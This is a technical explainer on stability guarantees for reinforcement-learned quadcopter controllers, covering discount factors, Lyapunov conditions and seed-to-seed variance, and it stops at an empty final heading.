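# Stability guarantees for end-to-end learned control policies, and why they depend on how training turns out

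## Feedback, stability and what an end-to-end policy changes

An end-to-end learned control policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings, or an estimate of a machine's motion, directly into motor commands. Engineers usually train one by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, in a simulator. The best-known examples fly small drones. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues report in *MonoRace* (2026) that a Delft University of Technology drone with such a policy won a knockout race against three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025.

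A stability guarantee is a proof, or some weaker argument, that a controlled machine returns to its intended motion after a disturbance. Engineers can often work this out on paper for a classical controller before anyone builds the machine. They can rarely do so for a learned policy, because its behaviour depends on thousands of numbers, called weights, whose final values are not known until training ends. A second training run with a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) produces different weights. Unless the designer has built the guarantee into the structure of the network, engineers therefore have to assess stability after training, and the result holds only for the weights from that run.

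### A quadcopter in hover

One example is a quadcopter, a drone with four propellers, that has to hover one metre above the floor. Its frame, motors, propellers and sensors make up the plant, the physical system under control. The motors are the actuators, which turn commands into forces. The state is the list of numbers that, together with the commands, determines how the plant moves next. *End-to-end Neural Network Based Optimal Quadcopter Control* (Ferede, de Croon and colleagues, 2023) uses a model fitted to a small commercial drone. The state in that model has sixteen entries: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, and four for the propeller speeds.

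The controller, called the policy in reinforcement learning, is the rule that maps the drone's state to four motor commands many times a second. The commands change the drone's motion and therefore its state, which determines the next commands. The drone (the plant) and the controller together form the closed loop. Stability is a property of the pair, so a controller that keeps one drone steady can make another unstable.

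In symbols, the plant obeys ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the commands. The policy sets u = π(x), so the closed loop is ẋ = f(x, π(x)). Choose coordinates so that x = 0 means "hovering at the right spot", and write ‖x‖ for the distance from there. The usual definitions, which MIT OpenCourseWare gives in much this form, are then short. The target is stable if a drone that starts near enough to it stays as near as anyone cares to demand:

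for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(t)‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0.

A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down meets this condition, although after a small push it swings forever. Asymptotic stability requires in addition that the motion die out:

there is also a δ′ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ′ implies x(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Neither definition says how large δ or δ′ is. A drone that recovers from a tilt of one degree and tumbles from a tilt of ten can still be asymptotically stable. Hence the third notion, the region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states from which the loop does converge:

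R = { x₀ : if x(0) = x₀, then x(t) → 0 as t → ∞ }.

A racing drone never hovers, so the same definitions apply to its deviation from a reference path rather than from a point.

### Three things that stability is not

Papers on learned flight use the word "stable" loosely. Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017) flew one of the early networks that map a drone's state to rotor thrusts. In *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*, they call their learning algorithm stable, meaning that training converges. They also assess the "stability of the policy", which they tested by starting a simulated drone in 100 random states and counting how often it touched the ground. The network failed 4% of the time, while a linear model predictive controller, a conventional method that plans ahead with a simplified model, failed 71% of the time.

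Smooth convergence during training shows that the average score settled as the search adjusted the policy's weights. A control loop that uses the final weights may still oscillate.

The crash count comes closer, but it measures average performance over finite flights from a particular spread of starting states. Some of the crashes were unavoidable, since no controller can save a drone that is upside down near the ground and falling at full speed, and the count does not distinguish these from crashes caused by a hole in the region of attraction. The other flights did not necessarily converge either. In simulation, the same policy settled 1.3 cm from its target. This error is too small to matter in practice, and Hwangbo and colleagues point out that a constant offset would mostly remove it, but strictly speaking x = 0 was not an equilibrium of that loop.

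Safety, meaning that the system never enters a forbidden state, is a separate property. A drone may converge to hover from every nearby start but follow a path that would take it through the floor. Another may circle the room forever without touching anything, so it is safe but not asymptotically stable.

### The classical cascade

Most drones fly on a stack of simple controllers, each of which feeds the next. *Controller Diagrams*, from the documentation of the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, describes the standard version. The position loop multiplies the position error by a gain to get a target velocity. The velocity loop compares that with the actual velocity and computes a target acceleration. Since a quadcopter can only move sideways by tilting, the autopilot converts the acceleration into a total thrust and a target attitude, or orientation. The attitude loop computes target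 rotation rates, the rate loop computes torques, and the mixer, or control allocation, converts the thrust and torques into commands for each motor. The autopilot limits speed, tilt, thrust and rotation rate between stages.

In such a design, each physical quantity is an explicit term in the equations. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) models the thrust of a propeller as c·Ω², where Ω is its speed and c is a coefficient measured on a test stand. In hover, the thrust of four propellers balances the weight, so 4cΩ² = mg. For the paper's drone, with a mass of 0.768 kg and c = 1.563 × 10⁻⁶, each propeller must turn at about 1,100 radians per second. If the mass increases by 30%, the speed must increase by 14%, and the engineer only has to change the value of m.

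Stability can be just as open to calculation. Consider the vertical motion alone, under a PID controller, which adds up terms proportional to the error z, to its rate of change and to its accumulated sum. Ignore drag and the lag of the motors, and let η be the motors' strength as a fraction of its nominal value:

m·z̈ = −η (k_p·z + k_d·ż + k_i·∫z dt).

For positive gains, the criterion that Routh and Hurwitz worked out in the nineteenth century makes this loop asymptotically stable exactly when

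η·k_p·k_d > m·k_i.

Mass and motor strength both appear in the inequality. Suppose the engineer picks gains that make the left side twice the right on a new drone. The loop then stays stable if a load less than doubles the drone's total mass, or if the motors lose less than half their strength, provided they can still lift the weight. This headroom is a simple case of a stability margin, the amount of change a loop tolerates before it becomes unstable. Real cascades have lags, delays and limits that make the algebra much harder, and for strongly nonlinear plants engineers look instead for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every motion. In both cases, the physical parameters still appear in the analysis.

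Engineers also use them to decide what to do when the plant changes in flight. On a fixed-wing aircraft, the torque from a control surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so a controller tightly tuned for cruise would make the aircraft oscillate at higher speeds. To prevent this, PX4 divides the relevant part of the command by the square of the airspeed.

### What replaces it, and where it comes from

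An end-to-end policy replaces the control loops and the mixer with one network. The racing policy in *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) passes 20 inputs through three layers of 64 units and outputs four motor commands. It has 9,924 parameters, none of which is the drone's mass. Training fits all of them together to the drone's dynamics, so there is no single parameter to correct when the drone gains weight. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) reports updating the inertial parameters in the simulator and retraining the policy after removing the vehicle's battery and adding a protective structure.

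Training needs a simulator, a program that steps the plant's equations forward in time, and a reward, a number that scores each step. Hwangbo and colleagues trained for precisely the task of flying to a point and staying there. They used a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed:

cost = 0.004‖p‖ + 0.0002‖a‖ + 0.0003‖ω‖ + 0.0005‖v‖.

Here p is the position relative to the target, a the action, ω the rotation rate and v the velocity. They set the coefficients roughly, so that position would dominate. The learning algorithm then looks for weights θ with a high expected return,

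J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is an average over random starts and actions, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Hwangbo and colleagues chose γ = 0.99. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a reward one second ahead then counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds ahead for about 0.004%. Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, used 0.999 for racing, which moves the 37% point out to ten seconds.

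The policy update itself fits on a line. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, a training and deployment system for quadcopters, write it as

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ).

The algorithm estimates the direction in which the return rises fastest and moves the weights a small step α in that direction. Several of the flying policies mentioned here come from proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a version that restrains how far one update can shift the policy. To train the policy in *One Net to Rule Them All*, the Delft group ran 100 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, or about eleven and a half days of flight.

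Neither the return nor the update includes convergence, x(t) → 0. The return is connected to convergence only because a policy that brings the drone back to hover will tend to score well. Tedrake (2024) describes nearly the opposite priority in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes. In many cases, he writes, an engineer does not much care about the optimal controller and would be content with any controller guaranteed to do the job.

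### How far "end-to-end" goes

Researchers use "end-to-end" for policies with different kinds of output. Kaufmann and colleagues compared three types of policy with the same inputs and network architecture. The first commands a velocity and relies on a full control stack to track it. The second commands total thrust and rotation rates, which a low-level controller tracks. The third commands the thrust of each rotor directly, with no controller in between. Only the third is end-to-end in the strict sense, and in their experiments it transferred less robustly from simulation to reality than the second. Sun and colleagues define end-to-end learning as a mapping from raw sensor observations to actuator commands, yet their own policies mostly output thrust and rotation rates for a conventional controller to follow. This difference affects stability analysis because engineers can still use classical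 methods to analyse a conventional rate controller inside the loop.

Most flying examples take an estimated state as input. In *MonoRace*, separate software estimates the drone's position, velocity and orientation from a camera and motion sensors, and a network with three layers of 64 units turns that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. Policies that start from images are rarer. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) present *SkyDreamer* as the first racing policy to go from pixel-level input to motor commands, but another network first reduces each camera image to a black-and-white mask of the gates. The four earlier vision-based racing policies in their comparison all relied on an inner loop, and three of them flew on computer-rendered images generated from motion-capture data.

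A stability argument has to cover much more when the policy takes images instead of the state. A state-fed policy is a function of about twenty numbers. With an image-fed policy, the closed loop also includes the camera, the lighting and the room's appearance. A policy with memory, like *SkyDreamer*'s, also adds its internal variables to the state.

### Why engineers want such policies

The main argument for end-to-end control is performance. An inner loop needs spare motor power to reject disturbances, so the commands it receives have to stay short of the motors' limits, but the fastest flight generally requires running the motors at those limits. Ferede and colleagues tested this on a real drone over six laps of a small course, comparing an end-to-end network with one that commanded thrust and rotation rates. They had to cap the second network's roll, pitch and yaw rate commands at 3 radians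 per second to keep the flight stable. In simulation, the end-to-end network finished in 15.75 seconds and the other in 17.14. Over five real flights each, the end-to-end network averaged 17.35 seconds and the other 17.40.

The 0.05-second gap is far smaller than the spread between repeat flights of the same network, so the real flights hardly support the claimed advantage. They also show that the end-to-end network lost much more time in going from simulation to real flight (1.6 seconds, against about a quarter of a second). The Abu Dhabi result is better evidence for the approach, though a race compares whole systems, and *MonoRace* also had an unusually robust state estimator.

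The other attraction is less design by hand. Hwangbo and colleagues wanted to remove the predefined control structure, which takes human effort and limits what the controller can do. They still added a simple low-gain attitude controller to the network's output to stabilize training. Their network was also fast, taking 7 microseconds per decision against roughly 1,000 for the predictive controller. But much of the tuning has moved to the reward. Sun and colleagues complain that reward design for quadcopters relies heavily on heuristics and expert knowledge, and the six networks that the Delft team trained for Abu Dhabi differ in their reward coefficients as well as their training settings. Nobody can say in advance how changing a reward coefficient will affect the region of attraction, whereas the effect of a cascade gain on the loop is known.

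### What a guarantee has to specify

A stability guarantee for a learned policy is a claim that the closed loop with weights θ converges to the target for every plant f in a set F, every starting state in a set X₀ and every disturbance in a set W. If the disturbance never stops, the strongest possible guarantee is usually that the state ends up within a stated distance of the target and stays there. The claim is definite only if F, X₀, W and θ are all specified.

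The plant in the statement is always a model. Training over many simulated drones with varied parameters, known as domain randomization, can make a policy tolerant of a wider set F, but only along the dimensions that are varied. The *MonoRace* networks completed roughly 90% of their simulated flights with every model parameter varied by up to 30%. Simulated lap times matched real ones closely. Simulated crash rates matched less well, because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the vision-based state estimate, which caused some of the real crashes. A proof about the same simulated plant would also fail to account for these errors.

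Ferede and colleagues trained their hover network on flights that began within five metres of the target along each horizontal axis and with at most 40 degrees of roll or pitch. Good behaviour from those starting states is no evidence of how the drone would respond if someone threw it into the air upside down, a test Hwangbo and colleagues ran on theirs.

Disturbances need bounds on how fast they change as well as on their size. In the first flights of that hover network, an unmodelled pitching moment made the drone dive and overshoot its waypoints. The Delft group then estimated the unexplained moment on board and fed it to a retrained network, which reduced the overshoot. However, the training data covered only constant moments of up to 0.04 newton metres in roll and pitch, and a filter slightly delayed the on-board estimate. Ferede and colleagues expect the method to work only against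 slowly varying errors, so a gust that changes direction several times a second falls outside W even if it is weak.

A stability proof also depends on the network's weights. The Delft team took several networks, named after their fastest times, to the track in Abu Dhabi. They ranged from M23, which flew cautiously, to M16, which flew the two laps in 16.56 seconds. M16 was M17 after further training with a different reward, so a proof about M17 would not have applied to M16.

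## Theory: why a high reward does not imply a stable loop

Even if the final weights maximise the expected return exactly, the closed loop can still be unstable because of the discount factor γ. A plant with a single state is enough to show this.

### An optimal policy that diverges

Take a plant that obeys

x(next) = 1.2x + u.

Left alone, x grows by 20% at every step, which makes this a crude model of anything that tips over. The designer charges 0.01x² + u² per step, so errors are cheap and effort is expensive, and looks for the policy with the lowest discounted total:

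Σ γᵏ (0.01x_k² + u_k²), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, the best policy is a plain gain, u = −Kx, and the lowest achievable total from state x has the form Px². Control theorists call this lowest total, as a function of the state, the value function. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets the value at x equal to the cost of the current step plus γ times the value at the next state. In the linear-quadratic case this reduces to the Riccati equation, which de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) give for any number of states in *Discounted LQR*. For the plant above it becomes

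P = 0.01 + 1.44γP / (1 + γP), with K = 1.2γP / (1 + γP),

and the closed loop multiplies x by 1.2 − K at each step.

With γ = 0.6, multiplying out gives 0.6P² + 0.13P − 0.01 = 0. The positive root is P ≈ 0.060, so the optimal gain is about 0.042 and the loop multiplies x by about 1.158 at each step. After 20 steps, an initial error grows to about 19 times its size. With γ = 0.99, the equation is 0.99P² − 0.4355P − 0.01 = 0, which gives P ≈ 0.462 and an optimal gain of about 0.376. The loop then multiplies x by about 0.824 at each step, and the error shrinks to about 2% of its initial size after 20 steps.

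The optimiser worked correctly in the first case. With γ = 0.6, the stabilising gain of 0.376 gives a discounted sum of 0.256x², more than four times the minimum of 0.060x². Even applying no control gives only 0.074x². The stabilising controller uses control effort early to prevent later errors, which have very little weight in the discounted sum.

For this plant the switch comes at exactly γ = 0.8. More generally, take x(next) = ax + u with a > 1 and a cost of qx² + u². Setting the closed-loop factor to 1 in the Riccati equation gives the threshold

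γ* = (a − 1) / (q + a(a − 1)).

A larger state penalty q lowers the minimum γ needed for stability. With q = 1 instead of 0.01, the optimal policy stabilizes the same plant for any γ above about 0.16. With a = 2 and q = 1, the formula gives a threshold of 1/3, which matches a published example that *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) restates.

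When the plant has more than one state, raising γ does not always help stability. De Brusse's group constructed a two-state plant that is stable without control. The optimal policy keeps it stable for γ below 0.02, destabilises it for γ from 0.02 to 0.12, and keeps it stable again above 0.12.

### How much growth the discount permits

A change of variables explains these results. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, scale the state and the command at step k by γ^(k/2). The discounted cost of the original variables is then the ordinary, undiscounted cost of the scaled ones, and the scaled variables obey the same plant with its coefficients multiplied by √γ. Undiscounted optimal control stabilises that milder plant, under standard conditions. So the optimal policy guarantees only that

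√γ × (closed-loop factor) < 1, or closed-loop factor < 1/√γ.

With several states, the factor is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the closed-loop matrix. For γ = 0.6 the limit is 1.291, and the unstable loop above is below it, at 1.158. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for continuous time: adding a discount is equivalent to controlling a more stable system than the real one.

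An error growing at exactly the permitted rate doubles in 2 ln 2 / (−ln γ) steps, and the limit is easier to judge when this doubling time is converted to seconds.

| γ | Steps to double | At 100 commands a second | At 500 commands a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.03 s | 0.005 s |
| 0.99 | 138 | 1.4 s | 0.28 s |
| 0.999 | 1,386 | 14 s | 2.8 s |

The settings that Hwangbo and colleagues used for hovering correspond to the second row. If that task were linear-quadratic, optimality alone would not rule out an error that doubles every 1.4 seconds. The table gives upper limits on how fast errors can grow, and most loops will be well below them, as the scalar plant is at 0.99. The plants at risk are those with slow instabilities that the reward barely penalizes. A plant that grows by 0.2% a step takes 3.5 seconds to double at 100 commands a second, and with a state penalty of q = 0.00001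 the optimal policy for γ = 0.99 leaves it unstable. That penalty is extremely small, but a designer who tunes a dozen reward terms by hand could easily give one slow drift almost no weight. The table also shows that raising the control rate without changing γ shortens the horizon in seconds.

Low discount factors are still useful during training. *Discounted LQR* describes the common technique of starting with a small γ and raising it in stages towards 1. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) likewise treats the discounted cost mainly as a computational tool for reaching a stabilising policy on an unstable plant.

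### When the optimum is stable

The best-known positive result is in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017), which covers general nonlinear plants under two assumptions. The first is controllability, which here means roughly that some sequence of commands brings the state to the target at a bounded total cost. The second is detectability. *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs* (Benahmed, Postoyan and colleagues, 2022), which extends the result to other time-dependent costs, states this assumption as an inequality that prevents the cost from staying low while the state stays far from the target. A cost that counted only a drone's height errors would fail this assumption, because the drone could drift sideways forever without adding to the cost.

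Under these assumptions, the optimal loop has semiglobal practical stability, which means that for any bounded set of starting states and any tolerance around the target, there is a γ below 1 for which the optimal inputs bring every state in the set to within that tolerance. Stronger assumptions give stronger forms of stability. The theorem concerns the limit γ → 1, so an engineer working with a particular γ needs a more explicit result.

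Gaitsgory and colleagues supply a condition that takes three lines to derive. Let V be the value function, g the cost of the current step and x′ the next state. The Bellman equation gives V(x) = g + γV(x′), so

V(x′) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − g] / γ.

The right side is negative whenever V(x) < g/(1 − γ). If this holds by some margin at every state, V decreases along every trajectory and is itself a Lyapunov function. The paper's main condition is the same, except that g is replaced by the smallest step cost possible at x, so it can be checked without knowing the optimal policy. Since g/(1 − γ) is the discounted total of incurring g at every step forever, the condition means that returning to equilibrium from any state must cost less in total than incurring that state's minimum step cost forever. In the scalar example with γ = 0.6, incurring the minimum forever costs 0.025x² and the optimal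 policy costs 0.060x², so the condition fails. With γ = 0.99, the figures are 1.0x² and 0.462x², so it holds.

The condition also requires a cost function that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. A penalty on total thrust violates this requirement because hovering at the target takes thrust, so the cost there is above zero.

Checks of this kind are sufficient for stability without being necessary, and the gap can be wide.

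| Plant | A sufficient condition holds for γ above | Actually stable for γ above |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar plant of this section | 0.978 | 0.8 |
| Two-state example, Gaitsgory and colleagues | 0.846 | about 0.31 |
| Scalar example, Postoyan and colleagues | 0.809 | 0.333 |
| Two-state example, de Brusse and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The last row uses the group's new condition. An older condition covered the same plant only above 0.97. Long and colleagues narrow the gap in the third row by letting the Lyapunov function rise temporarily, provided a weighted average over several steps falls. Looking two steps ahead lowers the bound from 0.809 to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it close to 1/3.

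All of this assumes that the policy runs on the plant it was designed for. In *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026) instead design the controller on a model and run it on a different plant. They derive a single stability condition that limits the combined effect of the mismatch, the discount and the finite planning horizon. The mismatch must vanish at the target and grow at most in proportion to the state and the command. An actuator that loses strength meets these requirements, and in the scalar example a loss of half would turn the factor of 0.824 into about 1.01. Discounting can also help, because it damps the build-up of model error along the predicted path, and in some cases the theory then tolerates a larger mismatch.

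A different approach is to build stability into the reward. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Olkin, Compton and Ames, 2026) analyses one such method, which has worked on walking humanoid robots. The designer first finds a control Lyapunov function V, which some available command can always reduce by at least a fixed fraction λ per step. The reward then penalises V itself and any failure to reduce it fast enough. A known controller achieves the reduction, so the optimal total penalty is at most βV/(1 − γ(1 − λ)), where β is the weight on V and γ is the discount factor. That is always less than βV/(1 − γ), the total if V never fell, so the optimal policy is locally exponentially stable for every γ between 0 and 1. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) gets a similar result, again for any discount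 factor, by penalising distance from the reference path. The distance is measured with a control contraction metric, under which a suitable controller makes neighbouring trajectories converge.

When Olkin and colleagues add the effort penalty used in real training, the proof needs a further inequality linking the penalty, the decay rate and the discount factor. Someone also has to find the Lyapunov function first, which takes a model and much of the hand design that end-to-end learning was meant to avoid.

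### From the optimal policy to the trained one

Most of these theorems describe the exact minimiser of an infinite sum. Training falls short of that in several ways, and each can produce a policy that scores highly but leaves the loop unstable.

An unstable loop can earn a high reward partly because the episode may end before the error grows large. At 100 commands a second, a 1 cm position error that grows by 0.1% per step reaches only 2.7 cm in a ten-second episode, which barely changes the return. In a one-minute flight it reaches 4 metres. Discounting has a similar effect even in an endless episode, because it gives late errors almost no weight.

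The return is also an average. Suppose one policy crashes on one flight in a thousand, scoring zero, and scores 100 on the rest, while another scores 99 every time. The first has the higher mean, 99.9, so a search that maximises the mean selects it even though its region of attraction has a hole. Random disturbances further weaken what theory can guarantee, even for an exactly optimal policy. In *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) prove that the state is recurrent if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, meaning that it keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target but may leave in between.

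A high reward may also fail to imply stability because the reward does not measure it. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports on trained policies for simulated walking and running machines. The experimenters started pairs of simulations a ten-thousandth of a unit apart and estimated Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which nearby motions separate or converge. In four of the more complex tasks, every learning method they tried produced chaotic motion, in which the paths diverged but stayed inside a region of high reward. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee stability for such systems. That is right for asymptotic stability but perhaps too strong in general, because a bounded wobble is often good enough. The task in which the machine only has to stand is the most telling of the four, because a high reward did not require a settled stance even though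 that was the obvious goal.

The optimiser also stops short of the optimum. Gaitsgory and colleagues show that an approximately optimal policy still converges if its one-step error, the extra cost of taking its action once and acting optimally afterwards, stays below a fixed fraction of the value function. For the scalar plant with γ = 0.99, that fraction is about 1.2%. The bound is conservative, since a linear policy on this plant only loses stability when the error reaches nearly 10%. If some error remains at the target, the guarantee is only that the system ends up near it. Olkin's team have a comparable result for a learned policy whose commands differ from the optimal ones by a bounded amount. Both results need the bound to hold at every state in the region, but a training curve shows only an average over the states visited during training.

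Stopping early matters even for methods that compute each step exactly. One such method is policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's total cost and improving the policy. In *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs*, de Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues (2024) prove that the policies become stabilising after a finite number of rounds, which can be calculated in advance. Before that, a policy can have a finite discounted cost and still be unstable. For example, this happens when applying no control to the scalar plant with γ = 0.6.

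Methods that learn the value function first can end up with a worse policy. You et al. prove that the Bellman equation for a linear plant with n states generally has at least (2n choose n) solutions, only one of which gives a stable loop. For the scalar plant, there are two solutions. With γ = 0.99, the second is P ≈ −0.022, and its policy multiplies x by 1.23 each step, which is worse than no control. The total cost can't be negative when every step has a positive cost, but training that only reduces the mismatch between the two sides of the equation does not rule this solution out. A linear plant with sixteen states, as many as the quadcopter model described earlier, would generally have at least 600 million solutions. You et al. also found that value-based learning converged to unstable solutions in practice, and they propose a network that can only represent positive values. PPO adjusts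 the policy directly, so it should mostly avoid this problem.

The last gap concerns states that training never visited. Suppose a network learns the correct gain of 0.376 for x between −1 and 1, the range of its training data, and its output levels off outside that range. The loop recovers from x = 1.8, because the next state is 1.2 × 1.8 − 0.376 = 1.784, but it diverges from x = 1.9, where the next state is 1.904. The training score doesn't depend on where this boundary lies, and a network that behaved more erratically outside its data could put it anywhere beyond 1. Good training can make the problem worse, because an improving policy spends more of its simulated time near the target and collects less data from the edges of the range.

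### What "likely" leaves unproved

An optimum that is itself unstable, as in the scalar example, is probably rare at the settings engineers use. They use discount factors of 0.99 or 0.999, which are above every threshold in the table of examples, and a sensible penalty on the state lowers the threshold further. Tests on trained networks are also encouraging. Olkin and colleagues used PPO to train a policy for a double integrator, a mass that the controller pushes along a line, and the trajectories from all 2,000 sampled starts stayed within the theoretical bound. Long and colleagues certified the stability of policies that ordinary reinforcement learning had already produced for standard benchmark tasks.

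But "likely" in this reply has no probability attached to it, and it could mean for most tasks, most starting states or most training runs. Training runs are known to differ widely from seed to seed, as Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019) stress in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*. Under the theorems, the loop converges from some set of starting states if the policy is optimal, or within a stated error of optimal at every state, and if the plant is close enough to the model. For a given set of weights θ, a high return does not establish that the error bound holds over the whole of X₀, that X₀ lies inside the region of attraction, or that the real machine is within the permitted mismatch. The engineer still has to show all three. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*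 that optimality is hard to guarantee in practice and that most finite-sample theory bounds the return and leaves stability out.

For the scalar plant, we can tell whether the loop is stable by computing 1.2 − K, regardless of the training log. A network with 9,924 parameters has no single gain K, but an engineer can linearise it around hover and compute the eigenvalues of the resulting loop to determine whether it is stable for small deviations from hover.

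## Repeated training runs: how much the outcome varies

An engineer who has checked one network's eigenvalues and plans to retrain with the same procedure would like to know in advance how much the next control loop will differ from the first.

The seed determines a run's initial weights, starting states and exploratory actions. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a training system built on the Gazebo robot simulator, measured the seed's effect on a hover task. Five runs with the same seed produced identical weights at every checkpoint and the same final return, 18.43. Five runs with different seeds produced an average return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7%. All the policies were tested on the same fixed episodes, so this variation comes from differences between the policies, not from luck in testing.

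Fixing the seed makes a training run repeatable but does not improve its outcome, and the repeatability is easily lost. Beigi and Conneely (2026) report in *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* that training from the same seed produced different networks on a CPU and a GPU.

Small random differences can have large effects partly because of the loop itself. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recounts a theorem by Wang and colleagues, which guarantees that the return changes at a bounded rate as the weights change only if

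λ₁ < −ln γ,

where λ₁ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, measured per step. For γ = 0.99 the limit corresponds to a gap that doubles every 69 steps, or every 0.69 seconds at 100 commands a second. If motions separate faster than that, the return is a fractal function of the weights, and a single update can change it substantially. A training run that passes through chaotic loops on its way to a good one can therefore be very hard to predict.

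### Two benchmark studies

In 2017, researchers usually compared learning algorithms by averaging a handful of runs. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, tested whether five were enough. They trained TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, using the best settings they had found and changing only the seed. When they split the runs at random into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this result shows that a misleading comparison is possible, but not how often it would happen.

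Islam and colleagues also varied one hyperparameter at a time, with five runs per setting. On Half-Cheetah, a network with layers of 400 and 300 units performed clearly better than two smaller ones, including sizes that published baselines had used. With another algorithm, DDPG, leaving the reward unscaled gave much higher returns on the same task, although earlier papers had reported that multiplying it by 0.1 worked best.

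In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) investigated why results vary between training runs. They trained a DDPG-type agent from camera images with 40 seeds on each of five simulated tasks, chosen for their high variance. On a walking task, most runs did well and a few learned nothing. Those failures account for most of the spread in scores. In one set of ten runs, the mean score was 769 and the standard deviation was 350.

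None of the obvious causes explained much of the variation between runs. Pairs of runs that shared their initial weights and first experience, but no other randomness, had almost uncorrelated scores, so bad initial weights did not explain the variation. Replacing a growing share of a good policy's actions with random ones lowered the score only gradually, which suggests that success did not depend on a lucky discovery. Using pretrained image features left the spread of scores about as wide as before, and testing on only ten episodes added little noise.

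In the failed runs that Bjorck and colleagues examined, the commands stayed near their limits. The network uses the tanh function to keep each command between −1 and 1, and the function's slope at output a is 1 − a². At a = 0.99 the slope is 0.02, so almost none of the learning signal gets through. Most runs began in this state and escaped, but some never did. Bjorck and colleagues found that normalising the features that feed the last layer helped a great deal. Together with other changes, it cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by a factor of more than three and raised average rewards. Much of the variance previously attributed to reinforcement learning in general therefore came from a particular network design.

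### How many of the networks fly

Benchmark scores do not show whether a controller can fly a real drone. A Boston University group found this with its first system, Neuroflight, which trained networks in simulation to follow the rotation rates a pilot commands, while a separate mixer handled overall thrust. Dozens of the networks performed well in simulation, but only one was controllable on the real quadcopter. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) attributes this mainly to the reward.

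Neuroflight's reward was a sum of five terms on wildly different scales. Swinging a motor command across its full range in one step cost 100 points, whereas a command of exactly zero could cost a billion. The replacement system, RE+AL, scores tracking error, smoothness and thrust between 0 and 1 and takes their geometric mean:

r = (r_tracking · r_smoothness · r_thrust)^(1/3).

A small constant, 0.001, keeps every factor above zero. If a policy tracks perfectly at the right thrust but its motor commands chatter so badly that the smoothness term is zero, an ordinary average would still be 0.67. The geometric mean is 0.1, so good tracking can no longer make up for vibration.

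Mysore and colleagues report that every network they trained this way was flightworthy. The average tracking error in flight was 4.20 ± 1.14 degrees per second, compared with 5.19 for the one good Neuroflight network and 5.01 for a tuned PID controller. Smoothness improved much more. The main vibration in the motor commands dropped from about 330 Hz to 130 Hz and became weaker, and the current draw fell from 22.9 amps to 5.9 ± 3.1. They had to limit their flights with the Neuroflight network because the motors overheated.

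The paper does not state how many networks "every" refers to. Even three out of three would be very unlikely if only one in two dozen were still flyable, so the improvement is real. But a training recipe that works less than half the time could also produce three out of three. The improvement can't all be attributed to the reward, because the group also changed the network's inputs and the commands it was trained on. Their pilot judged which networks were flightworthy, and some of the approved ones jerked in roll or pitch when the pilot commanded a large change in yaw.

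RE+AL also shows that a policy can perform worse on hardware even as its score in simulation improves. With longer training, tracking in simulation kept getting better, but the motor commands on the real drone became noisier. Mysore and colleagues call this finding preliminary and suspect overfitting to the simulator. Because of it, they stopped training at about a million steps.

Other training choices also affect the outcome. Ferede and colleagues varied domain randomization from 0 to 30%, and Cheng and colleagues reduced variance by adding a conventional controller as a prior.

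### A thousand runs without a failure

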